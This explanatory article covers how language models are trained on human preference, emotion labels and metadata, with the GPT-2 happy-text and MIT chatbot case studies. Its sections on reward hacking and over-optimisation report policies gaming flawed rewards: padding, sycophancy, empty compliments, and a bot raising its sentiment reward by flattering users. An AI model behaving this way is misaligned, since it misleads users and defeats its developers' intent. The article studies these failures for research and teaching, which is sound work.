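# Training language models on human judgements of emotion and on metadata

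## How language models are trained on human judgements

A language model is a program that takes a run of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, until its probabilities match what people tend to write. At that stage the model is fluent but has no consistent tone. It continues a rant as a rant and a love letter as a love letter, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers have to train it further to give it a consistent tone or make it useful, and that training needs some signal of what people think is good.

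Language models can be trained on human judgements of emotion. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on workers' choices of the happiest continuation of a story, and Meta has since trained chatbots on the hearts that users tap under replies. Other developers have used emotion labels, which name or score the emotion a text expresses or causes, and metadata, which is data about a text or a rater, such as a quality score, an upvote count or the rater's country. The training methods vary less than these signals do, and most of them come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

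### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to get higher rewards in future. The rule by which it acts is its policy. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the reply is the action. The model gives each possible reply a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a two-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. Training the policy moves probability from some replies to others, since the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1.

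Developers rarely apply feedback to the raw model. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good replies to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of each token in those replies. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warm one calls the reaction normal and suggests a single practice run before resting. The advice is nearly the same. For supervised fine-tuning to produce the warm manner, somebody has to write warm replies for the model to copy token by token. Feedback training only requires somebody to prefer such replies, and it rewards each reply as a whole and uses the rejected ones as well. Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a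 good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Feedback training then has three steps. People judge a sample of the model's replies. Developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. They then train the original model, called the policy, to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is necessary because training uses far more replies than people can read. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports using at most 60,000 human judgements for a GPT-2 training run of two million replies.

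### From comparisons to rewards

The commonest judgement is the preference comparison. An annotator, meaning a person whom developers ask to label or compare texts for training, sees two or more replies to the same prompt and picks the best. A pick is not yet a number. To get from one to the other, developers use a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a hidden reward r, and the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

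P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt.

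The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). For each comparison, the training loss is −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply 1 point below. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

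The size of a reward gap depends on how consistently people choose, not on how strongly they feel, which matters particularly for emotional judgements. If every annotator finds reply A slightly more pleasant than reply B, A wins every time and the fitted gap is large. If A delights 70% of annotators and the other 30% slightly prefer B, the gap is only about 0.85.

### The KL penalty

A policy that maximised the score alone would end by putting all its probability on whichever reply the reward model rates highest, however odd that reply is. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Write π for the probability the policy now gives a reply and ρ for the probability the starting model gave it. Ziegler and colleagues train on the penalised reward

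R = r − β·log(π/ρ)

where log is the natural logarithm and β sets the price. A reply that has become ten times likelier pays 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own replies, log(π/ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. It does several jobs. The reward model has learned from replies close to the starting model's, and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. The penalty also preserves variety. And where annotators judge only style, it keeps the text coherent and on topic, qualities that nobody rated.

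The policy that maximises the average penalised reward has a simple form:

π is proportional to ρ·exp(r/β)

Suppose a cheerful reply has starting probability 0.1 and reward 1, while all other replies have a combined probability of 0.9 and reward 0. With β = 0.5, the cheerful reply has weight 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, and the others have a total weight of 0.9. Dividing 0.74 by the sum of the weights gives the cheerful reply a probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.2, its weight is 0.1 × exp(5), or 14.8, and its probability rises to about 0.94. It goes no higher because the penalty then cancels the cheerful reply's advantage in reward. The penalised reward is 0.55 for every reply, so shifting more probability to the cheerful one would not increase the average penalised reward.

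The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so training can make a rare reply common but cannot produce one to which the starting model gave zero probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so choosing the scale of the rewards also sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Ziegler and colleagues kept this scale steady by adjusting their rewards to a fixed mean and variance.

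### Four ways to use the reward

Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because turning the weights into probabilities means summing over every possible reply. Practical methods approximate it in different ways.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the classic choice. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely otherwise. A separate network, called the value model or critic, predicts the expected result. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 brings no further benefit above 0.12. This limit measures change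 from the policy just before the update, whereas the KL penalty always measures it from the starting model. PPO's drawback is its high memory use, because the critic is often as large as the policy, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used it in its general models. The policy writes a group of replies to one prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.7 for the first and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group apart from the KL term. *Rewarding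 the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by saving up groups whose scores differ. Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. So where a reward model's scores for warmth differ by no more than noise, GRPO in this form treats the noise as a large difference between replies.

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The model generates N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the example above, a model that writes the cheerful reply 10% of the time will produce it at least once in 34% of cases with 4 samples, and in 81% with 16. The method is simple and separates the quality of the reward model from the effects of the optimiser, but each answer takes N times as much computation to produce. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains on a dialogue task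 levelled off at around 128 samples, and they call the method impractical even for moderate N.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the optimum around, so that the reward of a reply becomes β·log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for a comparison becomes

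−log σ( β·log(π_chosen/ρ_chosen) − β·log(π_rejected/ρ_rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function. Training on it raises the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and does so most strongly where the policy currently has the pair the wrong way round. The policy need not write anything during training; a fixed file of comparisons is enough.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on an emotional task by training a version of GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive of two endings. At every distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. The margin was smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, where GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The largest models tested had only six billion parameters,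 and the tests compared how well each method met a given target, not which target to choose. Lambert recalls that during the arguments over DPO and PPO in 2023, many teams used one or the other so heavily that chat scores rose sharply while mathematics and coding got worse.

### Who gives the signal, and how

Comparisons requested from paid annotators are the standard input and the most expensive one. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data arrive in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Comparisons provide no absolute standard, since the chosen reply may only be the less wrong of the two. Annotators often mark how much better the chosen reply is on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly reduces the mark to a win or loss. Ziegler and colleagues tried having annotators rate single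 replies from 1 to 10, which would seem to carry more information, but gave it up because two careful annotators would use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed and people got used to its new output.

An annotator can label the emotion of a single text without comparing it to another. A classifier trained on earlier labels can do the same at almost no cost per text. Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier to build their film-review comparisons without asking people to judge them. Because the label covers only emotion, a joyful sentence can score perfectly even if it is false or irrelevant. It can also be unclear whose emotion the label describes. A calm account of a disaster may distress its reader, and a passage about a villain's delight is not happy in the ordinary sense.

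Users can rate a reply by tapping a thumb or a heart. These ratings are free to a developer who already has a product with many users. Each tap rates a single reply, which makes it awkward to use in methods that need pairs, although some algorithms, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, accept single approvals and disapprovals. The people who tap may differ from those who never do. A heart also does not show why the user liked the reply, and the user may have liked the facts or the flattery. Some companies also show ordinary users two replies and ask them to choose one. This gives a direct comparison, but these users have no instructions and little reason to read both replies.

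Implicit feedback is a signal that developers take from users' behaviour, such as the mood of the next message or whether the user keeps chatting, without asking for a rating. It covers everyone who uses the product, including people who never rate anything. It is harder to interpret than a rating, because a program has to classify messages as happy or not, and its mistakes enter the reward. The signal also doesn't include the cause of the behaviour. A user may write a sad message because of a bereavement rather than the reply, and a long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that they can't get a straight answer. These users have not agreed to judge anything, which raises a question of consent that paid annotation mostly avoids.

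Metadata about text usually exists before anyone thinks of training on it. A forum post has an upvote count, an article has a source, and a reply in an old dataset may have a quality score. Developers can use this metadata to filter the text, or put it in front of the text as a tag so that the model learns to associate the tag with the style. Neither method needs a reward. Developers can also convert scores into comparisons. Lambert reports that the builders of the UltraFeedback dataset paired the highest-rated reply to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. These methods are inexpensive, but the readers who upvoted a post were not judging what a model should learn, and the count also depends on how many people saw the post and which other posts appeared around it.

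Metadata about annotators, such as their country or age, helps developers see whose judgements they are averaging, though it is not itself a judgement of a reply. Suppose half the annotators prefer a formal reply 90% of the time and the other half prefer a chatty one 90% of the time. If developers pool the comparisons, each reply wins half of them and the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0, the same as if no annotator had a preference. If they fit each half separately, the gaps are about +2.2 and −2.2. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material that accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists this kind of reduction of many-sided preferences to one number among the ways RLHF departs from the theory behind it. To recover the split, developers have to collect and store annotators' personal details, and they have fewer judgements for each group. Even then, people who share a country or an age bracket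 can disagree as much as people who don't.

### Annotator bias and reward hacking

Annotator bias is a systematic gap between annotators' judgements and those of the people the model should serve. A familiar example is a preference for long answers. Lambert observes that long answers can seem thorough to someone who judges them quickly, and that models trained on many such judgements become wordy. Users who want a short answer then have to read a long one. Collecting more comparisons from the same workforce does not help, because averaging removes random error but not a bias that the annotators share.

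Reward hacking occurs when, during optimisation, the policy raises its measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended purpose. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a proxy gap as the true value of a reply minus its measured reward. They trace faults such as padding, inflated politeness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice) to policies that exploit this gap.

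The formula for the optimum shows how quickly a small error in the reward can come to dominate a model's replies. Suppose the cheerful reply again has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 2 to a string of empty compliments that the starting model would write once in a thousand tries. With β = 0.5, the compliments reach a probability of about 3%, which testers might overlook. With β = 0.2, they reach 58% and the cheerful reply falls to 39%. The average measured reward has gone up, but the model has become worse. Lambert and others use the term over-optimisation when this happens over a long training run, with the score climbing while real quality falls.

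A higher β reduces the compliments, and a new round of human comparisons would expose them, since no annotator likes them. Neither remedy corrects a fault that the annotators share. If they favour long replies, they will favour the long-winded model when they test it. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that testing a model with the same workforce that trained it is risky, because a good result shows that the policy has fitted those people's judgements but does not show whether the judgements capture what anyone cares about.

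## GPT-2 trained to write happy text, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether people could teach a language model a style just by picking the examples they liked best. One of the styles was happiness. The team further trained the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so that it would continue stories. Hired annotators then chose its happiest continuations, and their choices supplied the reward.

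### How the training worked

The model wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts that were 32 to 64 tokens long. Annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw each excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers instructed them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood implied by the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The researchers also labelled about 50 examples for the annotators to learn from, since the instructions could not settle every case.

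For four options, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a continuation's chance of winning as exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, where r is the reward model's score for each continuation. The reward model was trained on the human picks in a single pass through the data, and PPO then trained the policy on two million continuations.

During training, the program adjusted the weight β of the KL penalty to keep the policy near a target distance of 10 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). It raised β by up to 2% per update if the policy was further away than that, and lowered β if the policy was closer. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained model is about e^10, or 22,000, times more likely than it was under the starting model. Spread over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The mood of a whole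 passage can therefore change a lot while most of the words remain ones that the original model might have produced.

### What the trained model wrote

In one excerpt, Pearl and two companions want to help some terrified villagers. They walk into a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers behind the counter. In one of the untrained model's continuations, Pearl introduces herself and a friend called Mike. In one of the trained model's continuations, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously glad to see them. In another, he waves them in and listens to their stories with twinkling eyes. So the training changed what happens in the story as well as how cheerfully the model describes it.

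The training also gave the model a habit of mentioning smiles. They appear in seven of the nine randomly sampled continuations printed in the paper, and in none of the nine from the untrained model.

Three annotators voted on which model's continuation was happier for each of 1,024 excerpts from a part of BookCorpus set aside for testing. A model trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the model without this training 88% of the time. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons was hardly better, beating the 5,000-comparison model 52% of the time. Collecting new judgements throughout training made no difference. The annotators were not asked which continuation made the better story. The paper gives no error bars, because the training was not repeated often enough to measure how much results vary between runs.

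### Human judgement against a ready-made classifier

A developer who wants happy text could use an existing sentiment classifier as the reward instead of collecting human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a classifier they had trained on Amazon product reviews, using its log odds that a text was a positive review as the reward. Annotators preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier in 77% of comparisons.

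The samples suggest why. In one excerpt, Ailia looks up at Gunnar and gets to her feet as calmly as she can. The classifier-trained model continues with someone saying they love the whole room and intend to enjoy it. Another of its continuations praises "a great story", and both read like reviews by satisfied customers. The classifier had learned to recognise approval of a product, which only partly overlaps with happiness in fiction. Training widened the difference by pushing the policy towards whatever the classifier scored highest.

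The 77% result shows that 5,000 judgements on the actual task were more useful than a ready-made classifier from a related task. It does not show that people beat classifiers in general, because the reward model trained on annotators' picks is itself an emotion classifier. It had an advantage over the ready-made one because its examples came from the right kind of text and the people who judged the comparison came from the workforce that had trained it. A classifier trained on labelled fiction might have done much better.

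### Why noisy choices were enough

Two of the authors, who had designed the task, agreed on the happiest of four continuations about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main text reports 38% agreement between the authors and the hired annotators, but the appendix gives 44% for that and 38% for pairs of annotators. The figures for summaries show the same mismatch, so the authors probably copied the wrong row of their table.

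Pairwise agreement understates how much people's choices have in common, so either figure is less of a problem for training than it looks. Suppose every annotator picks the same favourite 56% of the time and each of the other three continuations about 15% of the time. Two such annotators agree in only 38% of cases, although the favourite gets more than twice the 25% of votes expected by chance. Many disagreements also matter little, because all four continuations come from the same model and are often about equally happy.

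The reward model also learns from thousands of choices. If a smile raises a continuation's chance of being chosen from 25% to 35%, then in 100 comparisons with one smiling continuation each, people choose that continuation about 35 times instead of 25, which could be luck. In 1,000 comparisons they choose it about 350 times instead of 250, more than seven standard errors above chance. And the reward model did not have to learn what happiness is from these choices alone. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

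More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). When they repeated the experiment with 33.6% of the labels reversed at random, quality still rose with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve, though the fit was a little looser.

Their noise was random, but the 2019 experiments also include a clear case of an error that the annotators shared. On two summarisation tasks, training on 60,000 comparisons produced a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, and *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the human summaries as accurate and better at conveying the overall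 message. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and an annotator in a hurry can check for copying quickly.

The agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the authors 38% of the time. On happiness, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the authors 44% of the time. The margins of error are wide, but the annotators seem to have judged summaries by a shared rule that the authors did not use. Their disagreements about happiness look more like noise.

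The same workforce made the training choices and the test judgements behind the 88% result, a practice the paper warns against. Training rewards a policy for exploiting any quirk in how those people label, and the same quirk then raises its test score. The smiles may reflect one such quirk. The paper includes random samples so that readers can judge for themselves.

### The sign-flip bug

At one point in the project, a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The intended reward was the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

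r − β·log(π/ρ)

Reversing the whole expression gives −r + β·log(π/ρ). A policy trained on that earns reward for unhappy text and also for moving away from ordinary language, so it soon produces gibberish, and anyone who looks at the output can see that something has broken. But the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty and left

−r − β·log(π/ρ)

The policy now earned reward for whatever the annotators liked least, while the penalty still kept it close to natural language. The best policy under this reward is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β), so it only reweights text that the starting model could already write, which explains the fluency. Suppose the starting model produces one kind of continuation once in a thousand tries, and that kind scores −4 while everything else scores 0. With β = 0.5, its weight becomes 0.001 × exp(8), or about 3, and its share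 of the output rises from 0.1% to 75%.

Annotators had followed their instructions and given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggest letting annotators halt the training if they see the output going wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

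In a video script posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jai and Writer retell the incident and suggest that a single deleted minus sign may have caused it. This is a guess, because OpenAI never published the details. Jai and Writer also describe annotators giving the explicit text low ratings through the night and thereby strengthening the reward for it. This is plausible if the run was collecting new judgements, but the original account does not confirm that it was.

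### Reward against natural text

Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they trained without a KL penalty, even with the signs correct. Trained on the product-review classifier alone, the policy produced the same string for every excerpt printed in the paper, starting with "These These These" and later repeating "easily". The classifier gave such text a 99.97% chance of being positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

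The penalty let the authors choose how far the policy moved from the starting model. As it moved further, its reward rose and its writing became less natural. Because the classifier's scores were known exactly, the authors could estimate the highest possible reward at each distance by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, the policy was still well short of that limit, but longer training closed most of the gap.

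The 2023 film-review test of DPO against PPO relied on the same kind of graph. Rafailov and colleagues treated their sentiment classifier as the true reward by definition and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different settings. Sentiment suits such a test because the classifier can score every output exactly and at no cost, which is impossible when the true reward is human judgement. The classifier also matched the text better than in the 2019 study, which paired product reviews with novels. But nobody checked whether people found the reviews positive, or good, which was the question raised by the 77% result.

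### Measuring over-optimisation

A graph of reward against distance cannot show when more reward starts to mean worse text. Finding that point requires scoring the same outputs with another measure that the policy was not trained on. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model instead of humans in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

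Their "gold" reward model had six billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

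Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

best-of-N selection: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at the start and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, that is d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. The gold score there is 1.25. Picking from 60,000 replies takes the policy to 10 nats and the score down to 1.16. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1).

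Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though this may depend on the settings used.

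The main limitation is that the gold model stands in for the annotators, so the experiment tests how well a reward model matches the labels it learned from, but not how well those labels match what people want. In the summarisation case above, a gold model trained on the annotators' choices would have given the copying high scores.

### What later work has added and corrected

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. This is like picking the tallest person from a crowd. A bigger crowd contains a taller person, but the improvement shrinks quickly as the crowd grows, and you can only pick reliably among people you have compared. If K is much smaller than log M, some of the data is wasted, and if K is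 much larger, the policy optimizes for errors in the reward model.

The formula fits the 2019 results surprisingly well. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 8%, and Ziegler and colleagues saw almost no gain from that increase. The logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5, not far from their target of 10 nats. The fit may be partly coincidence, because the formula does not specify its constants and was tested with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge and without training a policy.

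Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the data do not favour either curve. For best-of-N, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly on an imperfect reward must eventually lower true quality, and offers a method for choosing a number of replies small enough to avoid this.

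The usual remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest output and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues had only calculated the effect of this, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and a simulated annotator, and found that the reward models improved, contrary to that assumption. In the first round the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after three rounds, however, and some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

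Other work questions the KL penalty itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that KL divergence is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable, because a policy can go wrong close to the starting model or stay safe much further away. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one trained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar replies. The benefit with the ordinary model need not contradict the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, since stopping early greatly helps a policy that would otherwise be trained past its peak performance.

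The penalty can also fail if the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses this problem, which is known as catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a reply that the starting model would write once in a billion tries. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion reply scores about 6 above average, so the move raises the mean reward by about 0.06. If the reward model gives that reply 10,000, the move raises the mean by about 100, but the KL divergence is still only about 0.15 nats.

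The closest recent counterpart to the happy-story experiment is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026). They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges, and measured quality with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the larger judge's verdicts more often than judges that answered immediately, but the latter trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later, when its accuracy was 82.3%. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of texts therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work in training, where the texts keep changing.

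Two of their other findings complicate the 2022 results. First, under a reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps and a policy half its size after about 320, which suggests that bigger policies can exploit a judge sooner. Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence rather than steps, so the comparison with their work is loose. Second, weakening the pull towards the starting model mostly raised the larger judge's ratings, which were highest at the weakest setting tested. Those runs had therefore probably not reached the point where more optimisation does harm.

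In one setting, the best-rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. The judges compared only two stories at a time, so they could not tell that nearly all the others began the same way.

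## Chatbots trained on their users' sentiment and laughter, 2019–2020

In the same year that annotators judged text to train GPT-2 to write happily, a team at MIT tried to train chatbots without asking anyone for a judgement. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, based the reward on how people replied to the bot. Someone who enjoys a conversation tends to write cheerful messages, laugh and keep typing.

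The bots were small recurrent networks with about 95 million parameters, which the team had first trained on film dialogue and Reddit chats. They had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, wrote at most 30 tokens per reply and used only the last five messages as context.

### How each reaction became a number

For sentiment, the team used DeepMoji, a model that other researchers had trained to predict the emojis in tweets. DeepMoji gives each of 64 common emojis a probability of fitting a message. The team assigned each emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, then multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results. If a smile has weight 1 and a sob has weight −1, a message rated 70% smile and 30% sob scores 0.4. The team used the score of each user message to reward the bot's reply just before it. A separate reward for improving mood depended on whether the most positive moment of the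 conversation came after the most negative one.

The laughter reward was the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's answer, so "hahaha" counted as three. A literal search would also find "ha" in "that" and "what", and the paper does not specify whether the program excluded such words. Another reward was the number of words the user typed.

Conversation length was harder to convert into a reward for each reply, because it describes the whole conversation. In a conversation of N turns, reply n received a reward of γ^(N−n)·N, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and ten turns, the ninth reply receives 5, the eighth 2.5 and the first only 0.02. This is an odd way to reward a bot for keeping people talking, since the replies just before the user left get most of the credit.

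Two more rewards depended on what the bot wrote. One was higher when the reply was close in meaning to the user's message. The other gave 0.5 for a question word such as "where" and another 0.5 for a question mark. The total reward was a weighted sum of all seven, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16. The question reward had the highest weight.

### Why the learning had to be offline

The MIT team considered live training unsafe because the bot would try out each change on real people. In 2016 Microsoft had deleted a chatbot that began praising Hitler within 24 hours. The team instead put more than 40 earlier chatbots on a website, logged conversations for several months and trained new bots on the 14,232 stored exchanges. It could then test the new bots before releasing them. The team could also invent a reward afterwards and apply it to the logged conversations.

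The drawback is that a log contains people's answers only to replies that some bot actually sent. Nobody knows how the user would have answered a different one, so the new bot has to estimate it. The team used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the bot chooses a particular next word:

Q(s, a) = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the next word, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the conversation with that word added. The maximum is over every word a′ that could follow a, and γ, again 0.5, discounts later rewards.

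The maximum of 20,000 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose every word is really worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then typically be about 4, and the formula passes half of that error back to the previous word. A bot that trained live would try the overrated word, get a poor response and lower its estimate, but a bot that trains on a log never gets that correction, so it drifts towards words that the log hardly covers.

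The team countered this in two ways. It ran the network that estimates later rewards five times, with different parts randomly switched off, and used the lowest result, so that uncertainty lowered a word's value instead of raising it. It also added a KL penalty, which made a much bigger difference. For each word, the bot now earned

r/2 − log(π/ρ)

This is half of Ziegler and colleagues' penalised reward with β = 2, except that π and ρ are the probabilities of a single word instead of a whole reply.

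### With and without the KL penalty

Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn, and every reply ran to the 30-token limit. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", it answered with fragments such as "where did you get??" and "how do you work for you". The reward for asking questions was the easiest to earn, because the bot received it in full for using one question word and a question mark, whatever the user did next.

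The padding is harder to explain, since none of the seven rewards was given for the length of the bot's own replies. It may come from the overestimated values, because the bot keeps writing as long as some next word appears valuable. The penalty curbs both faults, since both lead to unnatural sentences.

With the penalty, the bot answered the same greeting by saying it was glad to see the user and happy that they were not alone. All the bots trained this way on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. The team measured this by counting phrases such as "no worries", "you're not alone" and "excited". The bot trained only on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. The bot trained on the number of words people typed became very polite, but it was not the best at getting people to type more.

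The user who heard that they were not alone replied, "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" The reply earns a high sentiment score, but people return a kind remark out of politeness, even in an unproductive conversation. A bot can therefore raise its reward by giving compliments.

### What the raters thought

The team recruited 90 crowd workers, who gave 718 ratings and chatted for at least three turns with each bot they rated. Each rating covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, for a total between 5 and 35. With all seven rewards combined, the bot without a KL penalty scored 11.91, while versions with the penalty scored between 13.98 and 14.67.

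The team also trained a separate bot for each reward, and one on the upvotes and downvotes users could give individual replies. The sentiment bot had the highest total, 15.40, and the vote bot scored 13.00. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals such as sentiment are a more scalable way to learn what people like.

The evidence for this is thin. The 95% margins are ±1.49 for sentiment and ±1.65 for votes. If the ratings are independent, the gap of 2.4 points is about twice its standard error. That would be fair evidence from a single planned comparison, but the team compared eight bots, which makes 28 possible pairs. The bot trained on asking questions came second, with 14.71, although its reward involves no human reaction. The vote bot's low score may also be due more to a lack of training data than to the kind of signal, because users rarely voted. A company with many more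 users, such as Meta with its heart reactions, has less of a shortage.

A more damaging result appears in a footnote, without figures. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the model before reinforcement learning, but did not get better quality ratings. The team's next paper gives the starting model's score as 18.59, more than three points above the sentiment bot's.

### The 2020 follow-up

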